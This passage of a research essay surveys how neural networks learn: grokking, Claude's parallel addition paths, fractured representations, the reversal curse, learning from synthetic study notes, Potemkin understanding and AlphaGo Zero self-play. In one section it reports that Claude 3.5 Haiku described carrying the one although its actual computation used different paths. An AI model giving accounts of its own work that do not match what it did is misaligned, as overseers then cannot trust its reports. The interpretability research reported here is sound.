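The sudden improvement came from a gradual change inside the network. The training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favors solutions that work with small weights. After the network had memorized its examples, the method of angles grew steadily for thousands of passes while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The accuracy jumped only when weight decay then removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network did not grok. *Explaining grokking through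 circuit efficiency* (2023) describes this as a competition between a circuit that memorizes and one that generalizes. The general circuit eventually prevails because it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. Anyone who tracked only the test accuracy would have dated the new understanding much too late, and the same mistake could be made with sudden jumps during reinforcement learning.

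This is a very clear case of creation. The network had no text, so it cannot have read about cosines, and the examples didn't mention angles. Mathematicians already knew the method, but on Benson-Tilsen's account that doesn't matter. People helped by choosing the task, the network's design and the weight decay, and the pattern was already there in the sums. So the network was learning from data, the milder form of internal creativity, rather than searching beyond the data.

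This example fits the second half of Benson-Tilsen's guess less well. The change did affect the whole network, which came to represent all 113 numbers differently, but the network was tiny and had only one task. Small separate elements did come first, as memorized answers, but the general method seems to have developed alongside them, and training then removed the memorized answers.

Similar structure has turned up in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric formulas in an image-generating network that had learned the sums from pictures. But networks don't always learn this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier work in which different training settings led to quite different mechanisms for the same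 task.

Multiplication was harder to decipher. Earlier researchers had looked inside networks that multiply modulo a prime number and found a dense mix of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they had used the wrong mathematical tool, one suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, in that order. The numbers 2 and 6 are second and third in the list, and adding those positions gives five. The fifth number is 5, which is the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. When the analysis takes this reordering into account, only a few clean frequencies remain, so a mechanism that looks messy may only need a better description.

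### Two ways of adding in one model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, was trained on plenty of text about addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail Anthropic's finding that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths. The researchers trained a second network to stand in for the model's neurons with 30 million units that are easier to read, which they call features, and traced how the features affected one another.

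On the first path, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features behind the answer in the conversation where Claude described carrying the one.

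The model learned a rule from textbooks and developed its own way of calculating during training, and in this case the two are not connected. It didn't use the rule to calculate, and its explanation didn't draw on how it had calculated.

In this example, though, the researchers asked for a one-word answer, so Claude couldn't write out the carrying first. It might well have used the school method if it had been able to. The training data may have contained something like Claude's method after all, since people who teach mental arithmetic recommend estimating a sum and checking its last digit.

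The best reason to think that models develop such methods themselves is that the methods resemble those of the network that read no text. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reviews what researchers have found in other language models. In one study, low-frequency waves gave the rough size of a sum, and high-frequency waves gave remainders, such as the last digit. In another, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models place numbers along a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Height corresponds roughly to a number's size, and angle to its place in a repeating cycle. To add *a* and *b*, the models combine their helices. This resembles the method in Nanda and colleagues' network, which used angles but not size.

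Claude's answer about carrying was wrong for 36 + 59, but some models do seem to carry internally. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces wrong digits in longer sums to an internal carry that is off by one. A digit that is one too low means that the model lost a carry, and a digit that is one too high means that it added a carry that wasn't there. This reading assumes that the model adds the individual digits correctly, which the researchers checked separately. *Close enough?* describes a similar account in which the carry is a continuous signal, and noise sometimes pushes it over the boundary between two digits.

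### Whether the rest of the model can use it

Lindsey and colleagues found good evidence that Claude uses the same parts wherever a sum comes up, whether or not anyone has asked for one, as it would if its addition were integrated. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations. One observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that the observation would end at minute 45.

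The same feature was active in academic citations, which don't look like addition problems. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model worked out the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it computed 9 internally, then answered 27.

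Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. The citations therefore show that a model can reuse an element very widely, but not how often this happens.

One model can use structure that another has learned. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, took the vector that one language model had formed at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and put it into a second model in place of its vector for "Germany". The second model then named Paris as the capital instead of Berlin. Across 12 models, such transfers worked in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when the researchers used the second model's own vector for "France". No text explains how to arrange countries in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the models must have arrived at similar arrangements through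 training.

With a transferred vector, the second model also recalled 18% of the facts it had stored but could not otherwise recall. Those facts were already in its weights, but they were not integrated even in the modest sense that the model could recall them when asked.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

A stricter test is whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new kind of task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in solar systems it had never seen with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. In the seventeenth century, Kepler could also predict orbits very well. Newton went further and explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

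*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had made the same step by fine-tuning it to predict forces. They expected that a model organized around masses and distances would need only a few examples. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When they did the same with a comparison model that received the true masses, speeds and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

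A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the training data contained little information about mass, one of the quantities in the law. But that doesn't explain why the model left out the distance, which it could work out from the positions. The model seems to have learned a collection of shortcuts that predict positions very well but aren't much use for anything else.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 20 million games of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves. The models learned to choose legal moves at least about 90% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on small new tasks that depended on the board. They measured how similarly a model treated two games that had led to the same board, and how well it distinguished two games that had led to different boards. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 means no information. The trained transformer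 scored about the same on the first measure as a transformer with no training on Othello games (0.70 against 0.71), and worse on the second (0.62 against 0.84).

The trained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This confusion doesn't raise the loss of a model that only has to predict the next move. In modular addition, however, the loss measured how well the network applied the rule itself, and the network could get the unseen pairs right only by finding some version of that rule. Gradient descent builds whatever lowers the loss, which may be much less than what a scientist would call understanding. Vafa and colleagues also found that models missing more of the board's structure, according to their two measures, did worse on new tasks about the board.

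### The two skulls

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that training a network toward a fixed goal normally produces a "fractured entangled representation". A concept is fractured when the network stores several disconnected copies of it, each for a different context, where one would be enough. Concepts are entangled when they should be independent but interfere with each other, as when changing the hair color in a picture also changes the leaves behind it. They compare such a network to spaghetti code, with slightly different versions of the same logic pasted into many files.

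Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its color. The first came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and produced slightly altered versions of the ones they chose. For the second, the researchers took the same network design with random weights and used gradient descent to train it to copy the finished picture. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves of the skull come from shared parts starting in the early layers, and single weights control meaningful features such as how far the mouth opens. In the other network, nothing is symmetrical until the last layer, and changing almost any weight wrecks the skull.

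Kumar and colleagues think the difference comes from the order of learning. Picbreeder's visitors had found symmetry long before a skull appeared, so the skull image inherited it. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Its calculus can't build on arithmetic it hasn't learned yet, so it may develop a second, separate arithmetic for calculus. Budd and Scarfe draw heavily on this argument when they say that creativity depends on how a mind acquired its knowledge as well as on what it knows.

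Language models show signs of fracture too. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three tries out of three. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have unified its ways of counting, perhaps by something like grokking, or may just have covered more cases with separate tricks. They expect fracture to do the most damage at the edges of human knowledge, where there are few examples to cover the gaps. If they are right, a system could create many elements through training and still be poorly suited to the system-wide changes that Benson-Tilsen has in mind, because improving one copy of a concept would leave the others unchanged.

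The skulls are weak evidence about language models. A network that draws a single picture gains little by representing symmetry only once, but a network that had to draw a million skulls might gain more. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The better skull also owed a good deal to human taste, because people kept choosing symmetrical pictures. When researchers used the same evolutionary program to reproduce Picbreeder images without human guidance, the networks were more bloated than the originals.

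Kumar and colleagues also count Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 as a sign of fracture, because it relies on rules of thumb instead of a single algorithm. That seems wrong to me, because an odd method is a different problem from a duplicated one, and Claude used the same feature for 6 and 9 in sums, star tables and citations.

### Cleaner neurons

Late in 2026, several groups reported that language models are tidier inside than most researchers had thought. The usual view was that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could explain only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In a 2026 essay, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative signals separately and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job,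 and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more formally on a related model. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron signals in the model's specialized parts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons were also enough to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that a neuron responds to from random text.

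Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John.

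*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, too many for anyone to follow at once even if every one is readable.

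These findings are much stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture. If most neurons have one main job, unrelated concepts are probably not as mixed up as Kumar and colleagues feared. But a network could have one neuron only for counting pencils and another only for counting geese, and its concept of counting would still be fractured. The findings also don't contradict the orbit study, which tested a small model trained only on orbits.

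Evidence of reuse is more relevant to fracture. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, so at least some new behavior builds on old elements instead of duplicating them. The citation experiment also suggests reuse. To find out how common reuse is, researchers could repeat that experiment for thousands of elements, changing each one where it serves one task and checking which other tasks change with it.

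## What models gain from reading explicit statements

A small network can work out a method of addition that nobody has told it, yet language models often fail to use facts and methods they have read. How well a model can use a written statement depends largely on whether it receives the statement in training or in its context. Training can store the statement in the weights, where it lasts, but the model may be able to use it only when a question resembles the original text. If a user puts the statement into the context, the model can use it far more freely, but only until the conversation ends.

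### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested what a model keeps from its training text by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used two sets of 30 facts, with 30 wordings of each fact. In one set the name always came before the description, and in the other it came after. They then tested whether the model could give the description when prompted with the name, and the name when prompted with the description.

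| Order in the training text | Correct when the question follows that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that had learned what Daphne Barrington directed could not name the director of *A Journey Through Time*. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. They also trained the model on other facts stated in both orders, to show it that facts can be reversed, but this didn't help, and neither did using larger models or more facts.

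The loss function explains a lot of this. When the training text runs "A is B", the penalty for the second half is −ln *p*(B | A), so training raises the probability of B after A. The reverse question depends on *p*(A | B), which nothing in that sentence trains. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

*p*(A | B) = *p*(B | A) · *p*(A) / *p*(B)

A system with consistent probabilities would therefore usually raise both together. A language model won't necessarily do this, because it computes each probability separately from its weights.

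"A is B" is shorthand, and swapping the names does not always give a true statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the test more carefully. The text states that A has relation *R* to B, and the model must find A from B using the inverse relation *R*⁻¹. For example, if Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

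Berglund and colleagues used that example to test GPT-4 on real people. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to discuss private individuals. But base models from Meta's Llama family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

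An early remedy was to train on the text backwards as well as forwards. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu et al., 2024) reversed the order of the words but kept names and other chosen phrases intact, and models trained this way did far better on reversed questions. Other researchers hid parts of a sentence and trained the model to fill them in using the words on both sides.

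These remedies may not give the model a single fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two ways of training with hidden words. Models trained one way correctly answered 86.4% of reverse questions about the invented celebrities, and models trained the other way answered 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the celebrity's name, so that the model never had to predict it from the description. The models' internal signals for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. With one of the methods, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact.

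Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry. Their classifier could detect only linear relationships, so it could have missed a more complicated link. But if their conclusion is right, this is a small example of what Kumar and colleagues call fracture, since correcting one entry would leave the other wrong.

### Stored but out of reach

A model can also store a fact and then fail to retrieve it, even when the question asks for it in the same direction as the text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small language model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on questions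 about the other half, whose biographies it had also read.

With one biography per person, the model could continue the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies that gave the same facts in different words and a different order, it answered 96.6% correctly. Rewording alone raised the score to 41%, and five reorderings of the same six sentences raised it to 70%. Fine-tuning on questions did not make up for a lack of variety in the biographies, even in a larger model that had gone through them 1,350 times.

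Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal signals at each point in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right only about 2% of the time just after the person's name, and it became accurate only when the employer was the next thing in the text. The model had apparently learned something like "a person born on this date who studied at this university works at Meta", so a question that gave only the name didn't supply enough of the pattern. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was right nearly every time straight after the name. When the order of the other facts keeps changing, the name is the only reliable clue, so training attaches each fact to it.

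Another result is more relevant to system-wide change. When only some people had several biographies in the training data, the model also became better at answering questions about people who had just one. It had learned a way of storing facts that carried over to facts it had seen in a single wording. No text told the model to attach facts to names, so in this report's terms it learned how to read by using text as data. The change is small, but it affected how the model stored everything else.

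By 2026 the strongest models had few gaps in what they stored about well-documented subjects, and much larger gaps in what they could recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They took eight answers to each question and computed a grade:

*g* = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

In the paper's terms, a model *encodes* a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of two prompts that repeat the passage leading up to the fact. It *knows* the fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two in each direction. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first and 11–12% with reasoning.

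The reversal curse was still there, but much weaker. Among facts that it encoded, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning before answering cut the difference from nine points to two. When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, the models did at least as well in reverse, which shows that a model can recognize an answer it can't produce. These figures are not directly comparable with the near-zero scores on invented facts, because other web pages may state a Wikipedia fact in the opposite order.

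Models had a similar problem with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, almost as many as from the most visited. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about a fifth of the facts they did not seem to encode. Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mostly helps a model find the fact, much as a person may remember a name by thinking about where they heard it. The model had stored these facts without integrating them, and it had to reason each time it needed one.

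### Writing in order to read

A model can do some of that work in advance by writing about a text before training on it. Yang, Band and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), using 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. Before studying the texts, Meta's Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, answered 39.49% of four-choice questions about them correctly. Training on the texts themselves slightly lowered its accuracy, perhaps because so much training on so little text damaged its general command of English.

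The EntiGraph method has two steps. GPT-4 first lists the people, places and ideas in a text, then writes passages about how pairs and groups of three are related in that text. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After training on the new passages, Llama 3 8B scored 56.22% on questions about the texts without access to the originals. The original model scored 60.35% when it could look up relevant passages while answering. Training on the new passages gave about 80% of the improvement that looking up passages gave. Training on repeated rephrasings of the texts helped much less.

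It may seem odd that a model can learn more from 455 million tokens that contain no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model. It works like Swanson's fish oil argument, on a much smaller scale. A model that only memorizes a book may have a link from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C. EntiGraph eventually picks A and C as a pair and writes the connection down. If the chance of covering a particular connection is *a* in each round, then the chance of having covered it after *t* rounds is

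1 − (1 − *a*)*ᵗ*

Progress is quick at first and then slows, as it did in the experiment. It also has an upper limit, because EntiGraph can only write down connections that follow from the text.

GPT-4 was much stronger than the model that studied its notes. It could answer 51.30% of the questions without seeing the texts, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) largely removes this doubt, because its notes came from a model no larger than the one being trained. The model first proposes ways to study each document, such as making a timeline, quizzing itself or looking for analogies, and then carries them out. Lin and colleagues generated about four billion words by each method and compared the results on difficult trivia questions from Wikipedia and on questions about companies' financial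 reports.

| How Llama 3.1 8B studied the documents | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.42% | 6.00% |
| Training on the documents, repeated | 15.92% | 10.49% |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.74% | 17.64% |
| Training on questions and answers | 47.87% | 17.16% |
| Training on its own study material | 63.33% | 26.83% |
| No further training, but the document in context | 65.85% | 44.36% |

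When the researchers told the model in advance that it would face a trivia quiz, its score on the Wikipedia questions rose to 66.25%. Llama had almost certainly read the Wikipedia articles during pretraining, probably more than once, but its score of 7.42% in the top row suggests that it had kept very little it could use.

Lin and colleagues found that the question-and-answer material mentioned slightly more of the answers than their own material did, so coverage doesn't explain why theirs did better. They think the advantage came from greater variety, which fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found with biographies. Study notes from a model with 70 billion weights were no better than those from the small model (62.26% against 66.25%), so the method doesn't seem to need a stronger model to write the notes.

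The method is harder to use on a large collection of text. When the researchers added more of Wikipedia to the training material, recall of the original articles fell sharply. Using larger training steps and adding a lot of ordinary pretraining text recovered most of the loss. The researchers then had their model write a trillion tokens about all of Wikipedia. Training on these raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the full set of trivia questions from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model fifty times its size. The small model had scored far higher when its training material covered only a few thousand articles.

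In both methods a model creates in order to read. The facts come from a human-written document, and a model adds links, examples and questions. The student can make much use of the facts only after this extra writing, which supports Budd and Scarfe's view that reading is partly building. But this creativity is modest, because it mostly draws out what the text already implies, and the results fit in beside what the model knew before. A model can study its own findings in the same way, in which case it would have written both the content and the notes.

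### The same text in context and in the weights

On the financial questions, having the document in context was still far better than any amount of study. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods directly by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in context or through fine-tuning. On the invented celebrities from the reversal experiment, the model did almost perfectly with the whole set of facts in context. After fine-tuning on the same facts, it scored close to zero, although guessing among the four names offered would have given about 25%. Fine-tuning had taught it to prefer names that came at the end of a training sentence, and the right answers were names that had always come at the beginning.

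The difference also appeared in simple logic. The model was trained on statements such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", then tested on whether it would conclude that all troff are yomp. The words are nonsense, so the model could not have known the answer already. It scored above chance after fine-tuning, perhaps because some of these conclusions follow the same word patterns as the premises, but it scored much higher with the statements in context.

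This is likely because a model can search its context. If the question mentions a film, attention heads can find the sentence about that film and copy the name from it, whether the name comes before or after the film. The model can't search its weights this way because they don't store sentences, only tendencies for some words to make others more likely.

Lampinen and colleagues found an exception to the reversal curse that bears on how models integrate facts. They took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced its words with nonsense, and described it in 2,200 short documents. Fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some of these facts. If a text says that birds include eagles, for example, it may also say that eagles have wings, which gives the model another way to get from eagles to birds. An isolated fact about a celebrity lacks these connections. So the reversal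 curse may be worst for the isolated facts that researchers invent to study it, although obscure facts in real text are often isolated too.

Putting text in context has limits as well. For some categories in the hierarchy, the text stated only the larger category they belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. Having the text in context hardly helped with these. Longer contexts also caused interference, so the researchers included only one in eight documents from the largest sets. They tested a single model from 2024, and later models may handle long documents better. Even then, a text on how to reason would change a model's reasoning only while the text was in context.

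The two paths can be combined. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in context and write down what followed from them, including reversed versions of the facts. They then fine-tuned on these conclusions along with the original documents. This closed most of the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the one with the documents in context. The conclusions were already implicit in the training data, and writing them out made them accessible to the model.

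### Whether a description can teach a skill

The statements so far have been about facts. A harder test is whether a model can read a description of how to do something and then do it.

Fine-tuning can make a model follow a very simple instruction. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question, then asked the question. The models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time if the instruction had mentioned the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time if it had mentioned the answer first. Their training had also included a thousand other questions with the correct answers, to show them how such instructions work, yet they seem to have learned a sequence of words more than a rule of behavior.

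To test a more demanding method, Lampinen and colleagues invented "derivatoids", a procedure that transforms expressions roughly as calculus finds a derivative. The model saw some combinations of rules and had to apply others. It again did better with the material in context than after fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples. Fine-tuning improved when the model had first elaborated on the training material.

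Code allows a cleaner comparison, because a program is an exact description of a method. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained models on the source code of programs and tested whether the models could work out the programs' outputs for given inputs. Demski described the reverse case, in which a model saw only inputs and outputs and then wrote the code. Cook's models could often work out the output of a program they had only read, and one description could replace up to a hundred worked examples. They first had to learn from other programs how code corresponds to behavior, and they were still less reliable than models with the code in context. This is some of the best evidence that models can gain skills by reading, though the skill here was following instructions of a kind the models had practiced.

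Models have done less well with human languages. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues tested language models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave the models material from a grammar book, a word list and a set of translated sentences, all in the prompt. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

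When language models learned to translate a language from a grammar book, almost all of the improvement came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the rules. Aycock and colleagues found this by separating the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025). They found much the same with Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation program fine-tuned on the example sentences did about as well as a language model given the book.

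So the models had mostly learned from text as data, even though they had been given the rules. This is what the argument from tacit knowledge would predict, and it is evidence against learning something as system-wide as grammar by reading about it. But the evidence has limits. Linguists write grammars for other linguists, and a page on verb endings is of little use to a translator who must also find the right verb. Grammatical information did help the models with tasks closer to grammar, such as judging whether a sentence was correct. Models that reason at length before answering may also get more out of a rule than the models in these studies did.

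In an older experiment, a program used trial and error to find out what a text meant. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay's *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2011) describes a program that played the strategy game *Civilization II* with the help of its official manual. Before each move, the program simulated many possible continuations of the game and chose a sentence from the manual that might apply to the current situation. It learned from the simulation results which sentences were useful and how to act on them, without anyone labeling the sentences.

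With the manual, the program's win rate was 27 percentage points higher than that of a similar program without text, and it won more than 78% of full-length games against the built-in opponent. Part of this gain may have had little to do with reading, because the program also did better with unrelated newspaper text than with no text, though not as well as with the manual. The rest is a clear case of a mixed route, because the program used the manual to decide where to search and used the search results to work out what the manual meant. Today's models have already learned English before they play, so they have much less to discover about the text itself, but they may still need practice to learn when a piece of advice applies.

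### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests, for language models, the common assumption that anyone who can explain a concept can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete a poem in this form, it chose a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

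Their argument starts from the way exams work. Nobody can test a student on every possible haiku. A teacher can ask for a definition instead, because people tend to misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and most of these would show up in the definition. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and write *f*\* for the correct one. A keystone *S* works for people if

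*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*

for every interpretation *f* that a person might have. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, the implication may fail for them. A model can then pass the exam without understanding the concept, and its understanding is like a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time, but were much worse at using the concepts they had defined correctly. They misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed 40% of the time both at producing new examples and at editing existing ones. The researchers report the classification failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate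 so that guessing would count as 1.

What a model has read about a concept may have no connection to how it uses the concept, as with Claude's explanation of how it adds. We would also expect this gap if models store the two directions of a single fact separately.

The main reason to be careful with this result is that people can also define things they don't understand. Benson-Tilsen could define every term in a formula from topology without knowing what the formula meant, and many students have passed exams the same way. To show that the models' mistakes are unlike human ones, researchers would have to find that people who gave equally good definitions did much better on the same tasks.

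Some of the answers are also open to dispute. For the examples of psychological bias, behavioral scientists labeled Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting. Reasonable people might disagree about whether such a post shows the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Rhyme and meter raise a different problem because they depend on sounds, which models trained on text learn about only indirectly. These objections weaken the claim that the models' understanding is an illusion, but they do less to explain why models failed on 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example.

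The size of the gap also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct example 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62% of the time, so the problem is probably not a fixed feature of language models. Reasoning at length did not solve the problem on every task. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models trained to reason this way, was the best at classifying examples but tied for worst at editing them.

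All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In mathematics, the strongest systems can now apply definitions extremely well. They have solved famous open problems with proofs that a computer program checks step by step, and the program would reject a proof that misused a definition. But the program also flags mistakes while the system works, so the system can correct them. A model deciding whether a Reddit post shows the sunk cost fallacy gets no such feedback, and success in mathematics does not show that it would decide correctly.

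## New skills from self-play and reinforcement learning

A system can learn without human examples if it gets feedback on everything it tries, as DeepMind showed in 2017 with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. Language models now also learn by trial and reward, but only after training on an enormous amount of human text, so it is harder to tell whether they gain new skills or only get better at using ones they already had.

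### Two Go players with the same design

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of the game. Its network took in a position and gave each move a probability *p*, along with a forecast *v* of who would win. Before every move, the program used the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, and this search produced better move probabilities, *π*. At the end of the game it recorded the result *z*, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then changed the weights *θ* to reduce the loss

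*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when its move probabilities match those from the search. The third is weight decay, which favors small weights and also made the adding network grok. The network learned to predict in a single pass what the search had needed 1,600 simulations to work out, and the next search could start from those better predictions.

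In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, with a network of the same design trained to predict expert players' moves. The network trained on human games played better at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

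During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. Its games came to include five common joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in a corner. After 47 hours, the one it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later dropped this for a previously unknown variation. Ladders, in which one player chases stones diagonally across the board, are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

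Neither network read anything about Go. The one trained on human games learned from data that recorded experts' moves but not their reasons. The comparison shows that search can beat learning from human examples, perhaps because a player that copies people also copies their limits. It doesn't show how much a good Go textbook would have helped.

AlphaGo Zero also got part of its strength from search. After a longer training run of 40 days, the full program was rated 5,185, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015. The full program also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same method with the help of human games and hand-designed features.

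### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

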